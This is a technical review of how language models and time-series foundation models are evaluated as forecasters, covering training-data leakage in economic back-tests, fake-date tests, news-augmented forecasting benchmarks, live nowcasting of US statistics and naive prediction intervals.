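Saqur and colleagues show how averages can mislead by imagining an amateur who is good at running, cricket, football and chess and who, under a suitable scoring scheme, ranks above the world champion in each. Averaging relative errors can have the same effect. Suppose one forecaster's error is 0.9 times the baseline's on each of four kinds of series. Four specialists each have a relative error of 0.6 on their own kind and 1.2 on the other three. The generalist ranks first, with a geometric mean of 0.9 against about 1.01 for each specialist, even though a specialist's error is a third lower on every kind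 of series.

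## Back-tests on economic history and the problem of recall

A language model's training text includes a lot about inflation, growth and unemployment, so the model can use more than the figures in its prompt to forecast them. It has learned how central banks respond to rising prices and how slowly jobs return after a recession. But the same text also contains the outcomes for almost every period that a back-test can cover.

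### The first comparisons with economists' forecasts

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) shaped much of the later work. Despite its title, it compares time-series foundation models with the methods economists normally use, testing both on FRED-MD, a collection of about 126 monthly US series. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, who wrote the paper, later reported in *MACROCAST* (2026) that they had found that combining econometric structure with a pretrained model consistently improved on either alone, while further training the large models on economic series added little.

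The other paper, by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, did use a prompted language model. They asked it to forecast US inflation from past dates and told it not to use later data. Carriero and colleagues report that its mean squared error was lower at most horizons than that of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of US economists. But *BISTRO* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), rates its forecasts of the 2021 inflation surge as comparable to those of a first-order autoregression.

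That autoregression, or AR(1), is the usual benchmark in economics. It assumes that a series drifts back from its latest value towards its long-run average:

forecast of y(T+h) = a + b^h × [y(T) − a]

Here a is the average, h is the horizon, and b, normally between 0 and 1, measures how persistent deviations from the average are. With b = 1 the rule becomes the no-change forecast, and with b = 0 it always predicts the average. If inflation is 5%, the average is 2% and b is 0.9 per month, the AR(1) forecast for a year ahead is 2.85%. Beating an AR(1) is therefore different from beating the no-change forecast, and the difference matters most when a series moves away from its average and stays there.

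### How a small leak becomes a large gain

Telling a model to ignore later information does not remove that information from its weights. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa in which GPT-4 read company earnings calls from before the pandemic and sometimes included Covid when it listed the risks.

Leaks that only slightly improve a forecast are harder to notice. If a model's forecast would miss by e without the leak, and the leak moves it a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the error shrinks to (1 − w)e. With w = 0.2, a model that would otherwise only match the no-change rule gets a skill score of 0.2. A good forecaster could get the same score without a leak, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a back-test leaked.

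Crane and colleagues therefore measured recall directly. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web access, for the values of four US series in each quarter since the Second World War. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the root mean squared error of the recalled values, in percentage points.

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
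|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model recalls recent unemployment rates accurately enough to invalidate a back-test. The US rate fell from 9.8% at the start of 2010 to 3.6% at the end of 2019, an average of 0.16 points a quarter, so a no-change forecast one quarter ahead had a root mean squared error of at least 0.16 points. A model that repeated the rates it remembered would score at least 0.56 against that forecast without forecasting anything.

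Recall of GDP and industrial production is much weaker, partly because these two growth rates are far more volatile. Claude followed the business cycle but missed most of the quarterly swings. The larger errors in early decades may also reflect a more volatile economy as much as scarcer training data. Recall also weakened near the model's knowledge cutoff of April 2024, with errors on most of the series roughly doubling over the preceding year, perhaps because books and academic papers about a period appear long after the news reports.

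### Later information inside the recollections

A series can be unsafe for back-tests even if the model recalls it poorly, because the model's errors can contain later information. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of GDP and then revise it for years. A forecaster at the time had only the first estimate for the latest quarter, so a model imitating that forecaster should use it too. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the first estimates, its answers best matched a weighted average of the first and revised figures in which the revised figures had a weight of 34%. When they asked for the revised figures, the first estimates had a weight of 41%.

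Crane and colleagues also tested whether growth in the *next* quarter affected Claude's answer for the current one, even though the prompt told the model not to use later data. For each quarter, they measured how far the following quarter's growth exceeded professional forecasters' expectations, a surprise that nobody should have been able to predict. From 1990 onwards, excluding 2020, a one-point surprise went with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the quarter before, holding that earlier quarter's actual growth constant. The effect was larger for 1960–1989. It disappeared without the control variables and in the full sample including 2020, so they call the evidence preliminary. The test also assumes that the professional forecasts were close to efficient.

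Tests of data release dates gave clearer results. For every day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked Claude which month's figures were the latest available for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of the days, most of Claude's answers for at least one indicator named a figure that was not yet out. No single indicator had this error on more than 7% of days, but the errors fell on different days for different indicators. Many were reasonable guesses. For example, Claude placed the December 2014 employment report about a week before its unusually late release on 9 January. Changing the prompt did not reliably help. An instruction to accept any release that was at least 51% likely improved the answers about construction spending but worsened those about consumer prices.

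Crane and colleagues then ran the usual back-test, asking for forecasts one quarter ahead as of the middle of each quarter from 1995 to 2019. Claude did about as well as the professional forecasters and often somewhat better. Its errors were only modestly larger than when it was free to use everything it knew, including the outcome. They do not accept this as evidence of forecasting ability. They suggest that the model remembers some of the outcome, which improves its forecasts, but also remembers only imprecisely the data it would need to forecast well, so its accuracy looks good but still plausible.

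### Changing the date

Researchers can test a particular prompt for leakage without knowing what the model remembers. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in the Bank of Russia paper *Fake Date Tests*, change only the dates in the prompt and check whether the forecast changes.

One of their prompts sets the date at 15 May 2005, with a Federal Reserve interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate one year later. It tells the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 other than these figures. The second prompt has the same figures and the same 2002 limit but sets the date at 15 February 2030 and asks about 2031. A model that obeys the limit has the same information in both cases and should give the same spread of forecasts. The limit is deliberately set three years before the 2005 date so that knowledge of the economic situation in early 2005 should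 not matter either.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran this comparison for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and three US variables: the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth. They drew 100 forecasts per prompt and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. To see how often chance would produce such a gap, they shuffled the real-date and fake-date labels 10,000 times. They then multiplied the smallest p-value by 80 to account for false positives across the 80 tests. The result was at most 0.008 for every model and variable, the lowest value possible with 10,000 shuffles.

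All three models failed on all three variables: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were leading open-weight models of 2025 that answer without a long reasoning phase. A failure means only that the forecasts differed on at least one of the 80 dates. The differences were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic. In the early 2010s, the forecasts for the real dates kept interest rates near zero, while those for the fake date often did not.

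The models' written explanations show how the leak works. Given the figures for November 2008, the models usually described the start of a recession if the prompt had the real date, and put more emphasis on inflation if it had the fake one. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events that the prompt had ruled out. DeepSeek-V3.1 often did not, and its explanations then looked like ordinary economic reasoning from the three figures. Only the comparison with the fake date showed that the real date had affected them, so checking a model's explanation for forbidden facts is not enough to detect the leak.

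A model might also react to the date itself, for example because text about 2030 has a different tone. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the knowledge limit to August 2025 and varying the forecast date up to 2035, and the forecasts changed somewhat. Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, and on figures from February 2025 the effect of the date was as large as the supposed leak. The effect was much smaller for most other dates. Qwen3 still failed when the fake date fell in the same month as the real one.

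Passing the main test would not prove a model uncontaminated, since two contaminated forecasts can agree. The test was also not designed to catch a second bias. A model asked about 2005 has trained on thousands of documents about the economy of that year, but a model forecasting from today has seen almost none about the past few months. Eliseev and Seleznev propose a second test for this bias, with the knowledge limit set at the forecast date, but they did not run it because no model had passed the first. Newer reasoning models may behave differently on both tests.

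### Time-series foundation models and the same history

Time-series foundation models may also have trained on the outcomes they are tested on. Carriero and colleagues point out a second leak for economic data, which is that the training data may contain revised figures that forecasters did not have at the time. This matters because revisions to GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate.

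Jetwiriyanon and colleagues ran one of the few economic back-tests that include a no-change forecast. They used seven versions of TimeGPT, Chronos and Moirai to forecast New Zealand's annual GDP growth one quarter ahead from 1999 to 2024. Moirai's average error was about a third of the no-change forecast's, but only its small and base versions were significantly better at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.037. This is weak evidence, given that seven models were tested. In the pandemic years, when no-change forecasts did worst, no model was significantly better, because a few very large errors dominate such a short period.

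Part of the gain may come from the way annual growth is calculated, because three of its four quarters are already known when the forecast is made. The error of the no-change forecast is the difference between growth in the new quarter and growth in the quarter that drops out. If quarterly growth rates were independent with variance s², the no-change forecast would have an expected squared error of 2s². A forecaster who allowed for the departing quarter could reduce that to s², which would lower the root mean squared error by 29%. Moirai's gain was far larger, so either the rebound after the pandemic was easy to predict or test data leaked into its training. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues accept that the series may have been in the training data.

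The result also does not generalize well. In *Introducing BISTRO*, Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Moirai on data from many countries and found that it forecast GDP growth worse than an AR(1) at every horizon. They note that economic and financial series made up only about 0.1% of Moirai's training data.

### BISTRO and the inflation surge

The BIS built BISTRO to address that shortage. Koyuncu and colleagues made it by further training Moirai on 4,925 economic series from 63 economies. To limit leakage, they left the test years of 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023 onwards out of the training data, and arranged the inputs by publication date so that each figure appears only once it has been released. However, they used revised figures rather than the original ones. The training data also included the years after each test year, so the model that forecast 2005 had already been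 trained on data from the 2008 crisis.

The table gives BISTRO's root mean squared error as a fraction of the AR(1)'s, averaged over countries. The horizons for inflation and unemployment are 1, 3, 6 and 12 months.

| | Shortest horizon | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| GDP growth | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |

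Koyuncu and colleagues label these figures medians, but the unemployment figure of 1.23 is the mean of 26 country results, raised by a few very poor forecasts. The median is about 1.0. The best evidence for BISTRO is unemployment three months ahead, where it beat the AR(1) in 24 of 26 countries. For inflation a year ahead, it did so in 32 of 59 economies, little better than chance, although it halved the error in the United States.

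The BIS's main example is US inflation in 2021. In March, BISTRO, Moirai and the AR(1) all forecast a return towards 2%. In June, Moirai and the AR(1) still did, while BISTRO forecast a more persistent rise. By December, BISTRO forecast high and rising inflation, close to what happened. BISTRO's training data included this period. Koyuncu and colleagues argue against recall on the grounds that the training series had no labels and showed monthly instead of annual price changes, and that a model that had memorised the surge would have reproduced it exactly.

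That reply rules out a perfect copy, and the failure in March is further evidence against one, but the weaker leak remains possible. Prices surged in most of the 63 economies at about the same time, so BISTRO could have learned that a rise of this shape tends to continue without storing any one series. The AR(1) was also easy to beat here, because it predicts a return to the average. US consumer prices rose 7.0% in the year to December 2021 and 6.5% in the year to December 2022, so a no-change forecast of inflation made at the end of 2021 for the following December would have been wrong by only half a percentage point.

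### A model with no history to remember

Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST to avoid both kinds of leak. It has about one million parameters, against 120 million for Chronos-2. They first trained it on roughly ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and spikes, and no real ones. For each forecast date, they then fitted standard econometric models to the data as published at that time. They trained MACROCAST further on series simulated from those models and on reshuffled blocks of the same data. This takes nine minutes per date, so it is practical to repeat over decades of history.

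MACROCAST beat the AR(1) on about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon in FRED-MD, and on 86% one month ahead. Many of these series enter as growth rates. An AR(1) for a growth rate lies between two of the naive rules for the level, because it becomes the last-change forecast when its coefficient b is 1 and the mean-drift forecast when b is 0. Beating it is therefore a reasonable sign of skill over both, though the 80% does not measure the size of the wins.

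It also matched or beat Chronos-2, even though Chronos-2's training data may have included the outcomes. The design may still leak a little hindsight, because the researchers who chose artificial series with sudden breaks already knew that the pandemic had happened.

### Which back-tests are still worth running

Leakage usually makes a forecaster look more accurate than it is, so a loss in a back-test is more informative than a win. If a model may have seen the outcomes and still loses to a naive rule, there is little reason to expect it to do better on new data, unless the prompt handicapped it. For instance, Qwen3 sometimes answered the Bank of Russia's strict prompt with "N/A" or a forecast of zero.

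How much a win by a prompted language model shows depends on the series and dates tested. Back-tests on US unemployment and inflation since 1990 are close to useless because the models recall those figures too well. GDP and industrial production are somewhat safer in calm periods, but the fake-date results suggest that recall contaminates these too during crises, when a better forecast would be worth most. Back-tests of Chronos-2 have the same problem. Carriero and colleagues cite a study in which its lead over a standard econometric model was greatest in crises, when having seen the outcome would also help most.

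Testing a model only on outcomes from after its release prevents it from recalling them. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer the release date to the stated knowledge cutoff, which is often vague. Using only later outcomes leaves a small sample. If a model truly beat the no-change forecast on 60% of independent outcomes, a researcher would need about 200 of them for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from luck. One quarterly series takes 50 years to supply that many, and the series of different countries move together, so adding countries helps less than their number suggests. Live tests such as LiveMacroEval start from the constraint of using only later outcomes, and the benchmark LEAF measures how much old data inflate the scores.

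## Forecasting numbers with news and other context

A naive rule ignores a cold front that the weather service has announced, a jump in petrol prices that has not yet reached the inflation figures, and the average guess of professional forecasters. A prompted language model can use all of these, so it should have its best chance of a real advantage when given this information. The size of that advantage depends mainly on how far the information determines the outcome.

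### When the forecaster knows what will happen

The most useful information a forecaster can have is the future values of the variables that drive the series. *WhatIf-Bench* tests this case with simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, the history contains events in which one or more outside variables moved away from their usual setting and the target series responded. The model then receives the values those variables will take in one further event and forecasts the target. The link between the variables and the target is built into each task, so the correct effect is known exactly. The benchmark has 37,665 tasks generated from 100 target series.

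Claude Opus 4.8 reached a skill score of 0.725 against the no-change forecast, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.70. The best time-series foundation models, which can take the outside variables as extra columns of numbers, reached 0.61 to 0.65. These scores are high partly because the no-change forecast ignores the outside variables. Suppose a server's load is 40% and has risen to 60% whenever incoming work doubled. Just before the next doubling, the no-change forecast is still 40%, while almost any method that uses the past events gets close to 60%. Even an untuned XGBoost model, a form of boosted trees that maps the outside variables at each step to the target, scored 0.43. A forecaster with the same information but no language model could therefore achieve more than half of Claude Opus 4.8's skill score.

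Skill scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.85 when the future event repeated an earlier one, but only from −0.07 to 0.50 when it pushed the variables outside their historical range. Linear regression fell furthest, from 0.49 to −0.07, which is slightly worse than assuming that nothing would happen. A longer record of events helped, especially with new situations, but large differences between the models remained.

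Outside a simulator, information about the future usually comes as text. For *Context is Key* (2025), Williams and colleagues wrote the text by hand, including events expected in the future, and used human annotators to make sure that it was relevant to the series. A gain on such tasks shows that a model can apply written information to a numerical series, but not that anyone would have had the information in time to make the forecast. The same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain from a description of the future in *GIFT-Eval-CTX*.

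### Collecting news without collecting the answer

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Virginia, tests 16 language models from the Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Gemma families on six kinds of target. It gives the models news already published by the forecast date. Tan also led the ablation study that removed language models from forecasting networks.

| Target | Number | Test period |
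|---|---|---|
| Large-company share prices | 30 | April–September 2026 |
| Mid-sized-company share prices | 40 | March–August 2026 |
| Commodity prices | 10 | October 2025–February 2026 |
| Electricity demand in US cities | 3 | December 2025–April 2026 |
| Temperature in US cities | 10 | October 2025–February 2026 |
| Prediction-market questions | 66 | April–September 2026 |

LEAF's test periods fall after the models' training cutoffs. But the outcomes already existed when the software gathered the news, so LEAF is a back-test, and the searches could have returned information from after the forecast date.

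An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro searches the web in several rounds for each day or week in the test period, and each round receives the earlier findings so that it adds new items. Two other agents, one on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on Claude Sonnet 4.6, separately check whether each item is true and when its latest detail became public. An item stays only if both agree. This step removed 24% of the weather items and 73% of the commodity items.

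Search results can reveal later events even when they carry an earlier date. A June 2025 question asked which leader would be the first out of power that year, and the search returned an item dated 13 June that mentioned the Japanese prime minister's resignation in September. The forecast for the prime minister was 92% with this item in the prompt and 0% without it.

Tan and colleagues paid 47 specialists, including meteorologists, power engineers and financial analysts, to audit 500 items. With the checking agents, 1.6% of the items contained information from after their dates, compared with 8.6% without them. But a single forecast uses many items, and one temperature prompt for San Francisco listed at least 57. At the overall rate of 1.6%, that list would contain about one leak. Most such leaks would be harmless, because five of the eight that remained in the audit were early by only one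 day, which matters only for items dated just before the forecast. The specialists also found eight invented items, seven of them among the 100 about weather. One reported a warm, wet outlook for Seattle when the official outlook was cool and dry.

To measure the effect of recall, which also affected the earlier back-tests on economic history, Tan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the direction of share prices from the numbers alone. They compared a period before the training cutoffs, January 2023 to June 2024, with a recent one. Accuracy was on average 147% higher in the old period, but two of the 16 comparisons in that average exceed 400%. The median gain is about 99%, so accuracy was typically about twice as high in the old period. Gemini was right about the six-month direction of mid-sized companies 92% of the time in the old period and 46% in the recent one.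 US technology shares rose strongly in 2023, which favours a forecaster that tends to predict rises, but a rising market is not enough to explain that gap.

### Temperature and electricity demand

For temperature and electricity, the models get 14 days of data and forecast hourly values or daily highs and lows for the next three or seven days. LEAF has two naive baselines. One repeats the last 24 hours for hourly series (a seasonal naive forecast) and the last value for daily highs and lows (a no-change forecast). The other predicts the average of the preceding 14 days. The table gives mean absolute errors on standardised data.

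| Target and horizon | Last value | Historical mean | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 3.0 | Claude Opus 5, numbers only | Claude Opus 5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly temperature, 3 days | 0.848 | 0.877 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.808 | 0.639 |
| Hourly temperature, 7 days | 0.988 | 0.954 | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.774 |
| Daily high and low temperature, 3 days | 1.067 | 1.183 | 1.032 | 1.035 | 1.016 | 0.707 |
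| Daily high and low temperature, 7 days | 1.284 | 1.287 | 1.216 | 1.228 | 1.149 | 0.819 |
| Hourly electricity, 3 days | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.474 | 0.491 | 0.484 | 0.423 |
| Hourly electricity, 7 days | 0.674 | 0.691 | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.575 | 0.496 |
| Daily high and low electricity, 3 days | 1.120 | 1.181 | 1.014 | 1.015 | 0.926 | 0.753 |
| Daily high and low electricity, 7 days | 1.276 | 1.301 | 1.158 | 1.164 | 1.089 | 0.897 |

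With news, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest error of any method in six of the eight rows. Gemini 3.7 Flash was ahead on daily temperatures, with errors of 0.675 and 0.818. Claude Opus 5's three-day skill scores against the last-value baseline were 0.25 for hourly temperature and 0.31 for hourly electricity.

The last two columns show how much of the improvement over repeating the last value comes from the news. The share is 71% to 93% for temperature and 32% to 51% for electricity. It is lower for electricity because Claude Opus 5 already predicted the daily and weekly pattern in demand well from the numbers alone. Without news, its hourly temperature forecasts for three days ahead were only about 5% better than repeating the previous day, and clearly worse than those of Chronos-2.

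The weaker models did worse. Even with news, six of the 11 language models that forecast hourly temperature three days ahead had larger errors than the last-value baseline, as did eight of 12 on hourly electricity. Almost all of the models beat that baseline on daily highs and lows, where a three-day forecast takes six numbers instead of 72.

The news in LEAF's temperature tests also includes official weather forecasts. In the San Francisco example, the prompt contained the National Weather Service's expected highs and lows for the coming days and a warning of an approaching storm from the subtropics. The service's forecasters use physical simulations of the atmosphere, and the language model turned their written forecast into an hourly curve. This skill is useful because much information exists only as text. However, LEAF's baselines do not include the official forecast, which is the natural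 comparison. TimesFM 3.0 also did not receive the expected temperatures as a column of numbers, although *WhatIf-Bench* shows that it can use one. The temperature tests therefore show that a strong language model with a weather forecast beats numerical models without one.

### Share and commodity prices

The ranking reversed for prices. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true price. For language models, it lists the best result with news, which came from Claude Sonnet 5 for shares and Claude Opus 4.6 for commodities.

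| | Shares, 3 days | Shares, 7 days | Commodities, 3 days | Commodities, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 2.539 | 3.619 | 2.540 | 3.236 |
| Best language model with news | 2.606 | 3.751 | 2.620 | 3.285 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.691 | 3.934 | 2.734 | 3.630 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 2.909 | 4.157 | 2.840 | 3.741 |
| Historical mean | 4.865 | 5.619 | 4.325 | 4.763 |

The no-change forecast beat every other method in all four columns. Tan and colleagues explain this with the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect public information, and conclude that forecasting the exact price is infeasible. If they are right, public news cannot help much, however well a model reads it.

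There are two reasons for caution about the language models' price results. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model on the physical series, does not appear in them. The prompt also told the models, "Do NOT lazily repeat the last closing price", because Tan and colleagues wanted to stop them from scoring well by imitating the baseline, but this ruled out the best available answer. The time-series foundation models had no such instruction and also lost, so the no-change forecast would probably still have been hard to beat, but the prompt partly explains the size of the language models' defeat.

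The results contain what appears to be the average distance between each forecast and the last price, which makes it possible to check whether the models' departures carried any information. Working from numbers alone, Claude Sonnet 5 strayed from the last price by 0.956% on average at three days. If its departures were pure noise, unrelated to the actual moves, and both were roughly normally distributed, its error should combine with that of the no-change forecast like the two short sides of a right triangle:

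√(2.539² + 0.956²) = 2.71

Its actual error was 2.711. The same calculation comes within 1.5% of the observed error for all five language models tested. Without news, then, their forecasts were about as accurate as the last price plus random numbers.

With news, the models' errors were 2% to 3% smaller than the noise calculation implies, so the news contained a little information, but the models moved their forecasts too far to benefit from it. The news increased the average size of Gemini 3.1 Pro's moves from 1.13% to 1.48%, and its error rose from 2.748% to 2.873%.

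Tan and colleagues are more hopeful about direction. Given news, the models correctly predicted the one-day direction of large-company shares (up, down or roughly flat) in 37% to 44% of cases. Random guessing would score 33%, but it is a weak baseline. In the outcome distribution they report for these shares, 42% of moves were falls of more than 0.5%. If the split was similar for one-day moves, always answering "down" would have done about as well as the models.

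Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of how predictable each share was partly matched its accuracy, which is a better sign of skill. With the news, its one-day accuracy was 52% on the shares it rated most predictable and 35% on those it rated least predictable. This pattern disappeared without the news.

Two other LEAF results are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they might seem. In one, Tan and colleagues used the known outcome to choose news whose tone matched the later price move, and the error fell steadily as the share of matching items grew. This confirms that the models follow the news they receive, but cannot show that they would identify which news to follow. In the other, news improved Claude Opus 5's average Brier score on prediction-market questions from 0.440 to 0.288 close to the deadline. Every prompt asked for the probability of the outcome that actually occurred, so a model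 that simply gives high probabilities scores well, and the absolute scores cannot be compared with those from ordinary yes-or-no questions.

### Economic statistics before their release

Governments publish most economic statistics weeks after the period they describe. In the meantime, economists make nowcasts, which are estimates for the current or just-finished period. Much of the evidence is already available in petrol prices, mortgage applications and surveys, so nowcasting is a good test of whether a model can find and combine scattered information.

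*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LiveMacroEval, a live test covering 16 US indicators, from GDP and inflation to home sales. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B searched the web and produced a new estimate every hour until each official release. The main evaluation covers releases from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026, so no model could have seen the figures in training or found them online.

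The comparison forecasts come from three sources. The first is the consensus, the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists before each release. The second is the nowcasts of GDP, inflation or unemployment that five regional Federal Reserve banks publish. The third is auto-ARIMA, a statistical model fitted to each indicator's history at the start of the window and not updated afterward.

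The main score uses the stock market to decide which errors matter. Zhao and colleagues first measured, for 2,163 release times between 2010 and October 2025, how US share-index futures moved from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it. They related this move to the surprise, meaning the released figure minus the consensus, divided by the usual size of such gaps. An inflation surprise of typical size lowers the index by about 0.11%. For each new release they then treated the agent's estimate as if it were the released figure, calculated the surprise and the market move that it implied, and compared that with the actual move. With A for the agent's total squared error and C for that of the consensus, the score is

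(C − A) / (C + A)

A positive score means the forecast beat the consensus, and zero means it tied. The consensus implies no surprise and so no market move, so in this calculation it is equivalent to forecasting that the share index will not change over 35 minutes.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, meaning its squared error was 0.8% lower than the consensus's, but the confidence interval includes zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.029 and Qwen3-235B scored −0.028, each with about 6% more squared error than the consensus. Qwen3-80B scored −0.122, no better than auto-ARIMA at −0.118. Scores vary considerably by theme, as those of the two strongest specialists show.

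| Theme | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and production | +0.057 | −0.001 |
| Demand and inflation | −0.003 | −0.034 |
| Labour market | about 0 | −0.026 |
| Housing | −0.021 | +0.060 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents gain on production and housing because related data come out frequently in the weeks before the release, and an hourly estimate can use them. Inflation leaves little room for improvement because the consensus missed consumer price inflation by at most 0.1 percentage point in four of the five months tested. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87% of the average agent's shortfall.

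Market weighting makes these averages fragile. Consumer prices carry 33% of the weight and a survey of manufacturers 28%, so the 16 indicators count as fewer than five equally weighted ones, and an agent's error on a minor indicator hardly affects the score. The score also includes market moves unrelated to the figure.

The comparison with the Federal Reserve uses simulated bets at prices from the prediction market Polymarket. Every hour, each forecaster bets one dollar on the range that contains its current estimate. On GDP, the New York Fed's nowcast earned the most, and three of the four agents earned more than the Atlanta Fed's. On inflation, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast returned 92%, the consensus 44% and the best agent 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on unemployment. These results rest on one GDP figure, two inflation figures and two unemployment rates, which is too few to rank forecasters.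 GPT-5 alone placed 1,423 bets on GDP in a one-month window, but they all depended on the same published figure.

### Moving away from the consensus by the right amount

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried two other designs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent with a financial-analysis tool and a team of three agents. In the team, one agent researched the figures, another checked them independently and a third reconciled the two. The plain agent scored −0.080, the agent with the tool −0.055 and the team +0.020. The difference between the team and the plain agent on this score was not statistically significant. GPT-5, which had earlier tied with the consensus, fell behind it on the same releases with a score of −0.118, though a month of releases is a short test.

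Their explanation of the team's result also applies to the share prices in LEAF. Let k be the size of the moves that a forecaster predicts relative to the size of the actual moves, and let r be the correlation between the two. The forecaster's squared error, relative to that of a forecast of no move, is

1 + k² − 2kr

This is below 1 only if k is less than 2r, and it is lowest when k equals r. A forecaster whose predictions have a correlation of 0.25 with the real moves should predict moves a quarter as large as the real ones, and has no advantage over the consensus if its predicted moves are half as large or larger. The team had a correlation of 0.25 and a relative size of 0.10, for a squared error 4% below that of the consensus. The plain agent had a relative size of 0.34 and a slightly negative correlation, so making its predictions larger or smaller would not have brought its error below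 that of the consensus.

News can be informative and still make a forecast worse. For Claude Sonnet 5 with news on share prices, the three-day errors imply a relative size of 0.36 and a correlation of about 0.1. To match the no-change forecast, its predicted changes from the last price would have had to be almost 50% smaller. Shrinking them by the ideal amount would have brought the squared error about 1% below that of the no-change forecast.

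### Did the agents copy other forecasters?

An agent that searches the web can find other people's estimates and repeat them, so Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying. First, the agents' estimates did not move closer to the consensus or the Federal Reserve nowcasts as the release approached. The last estimate was typically 0.42 of a usual surprise away from the consensus, about the same as two weeks earlier. Second, for inflation and GDP, the median absolute correlation between an agent's day-to-day revisions and those of another forecaster was 0.11, and as many correlations were negative as positive. Third, GPT-5's largest revisions did not cluster in the 24 hours around Federal Reserve updates.

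These tests make it unlikely that the agents simply copied the consensus, but an agent could still have used it as one input among several. Zhao and colleagues argue that the agents had no access to it because Bloomberg distributes it only to paying subscribers. But for the July and August evaluation, they took the Bloomberg consensus from the website Investing.com, which GPT-5 sometimes cites in its explanations from that summer. The agents were also instructed to look for expert consensus. Three of the four agents would have done better by copying, since repeating the consensus exactly would have scored zero and they scored less.

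### The missing no-change forecast

Zhao and colleagues include no no-change forecast in LiveMacroEval, and auto-ARIMA is a poor substitute, as ARIMA was in *TFRBench*. In the July and August evaluation, auto-ARIMA scored −0.611, meaning its squared error was more than four times that of the consensus, and its predicted surprises were on average 2.6 times the size of the real ones. An agent that beats auto-ARIMA would therefore not necessarily beat a no-change forecast.

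The main evaluation included the unemployment rate, which was between 4.3% and 4.4% in both February and March 2026, so a no-change forecast for March would have missed by at most 0.1 percentage point. Qwen3-235B estimated 3.9% in both months and missed by at least 0.4 points each time. The published rate for March was 4.3%, and GPT-5's estimates were mostly between 4.40% and 4.45%, which is no better than repeating the February rate.

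On inflation, by contrast, all four models beat a no-change forecast. Annual consumer price inflation jumped from 2.4% in February to 3.3% in March as petrol prices rose 21% that month, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 0.9 points. In the first week of April, GPT-5's estimates centred on 2.5%. On 8 April, two days before the March figure was released, an official report showed petrol stocks falling more than expected, and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting pointed to higher inflation. GPT-5 raised its estimate to about 3% that day, and its final estimate was exactly 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B finished within 0.12 points of the published figure. Qwen3-80B had the same web access but stayed at 2.7% and missed by 0.6 points.

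## Ranges instead of single numbers

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with an infection and 105 beds for them, and the no-change forecast for five weeks ahead is 100 patients. If the weekly changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 patients, there is about a 23% chance that the hospital will need more than 105 beds, but the single-number forecast does not show this risk.

A prediction interval, called a range here, is a lower and an upper value that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. According to the textbook section *Prediction intervals*, single-number forecasts can be almost worthless without a range, because nobody can tell how accurate they are.

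### A range from a naive rule

The no-change forecast supplies a range almost for free. If a series moves by independent random shocks with standard deviation s, its change over h steps has a variance of hs² and so a standard deviation of s√h. With a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.64 standard deviations of the centre, which gives

last value ± 1.64 × s × √h

For s = 3 and h = 5, this is 1.64 × 3 × 2.24, or about 11 patients on either side, so the hospital's range is 89 to 111. The range becomes twice as wide when the forecast looks four times as far ahead.

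The width of the mean-drift forecast's range is proportional to √(h(1 + h/T)) instead of √h, where T is the number of past changes, because the range must also allow for error in the estimated drift. A seasonal naive range widens only once per cycle, so for hourly electricity demand it has one width for the first 24 hours and is 41% wider for the next 24.

A no-change range can be too narrow if the series has a drift. For the earlier random walk with a drift of 1 per step and s = 3, the no-change range would contain the outcome about 81% of the time at five steps ahead and 56% of the time at 20 steps. At 20 steps, the mean-drift range, with 25 past changes, extends about 30 either side of its forecast, compared with 22 for the no-change range, and contains the outcome 90% of the time.

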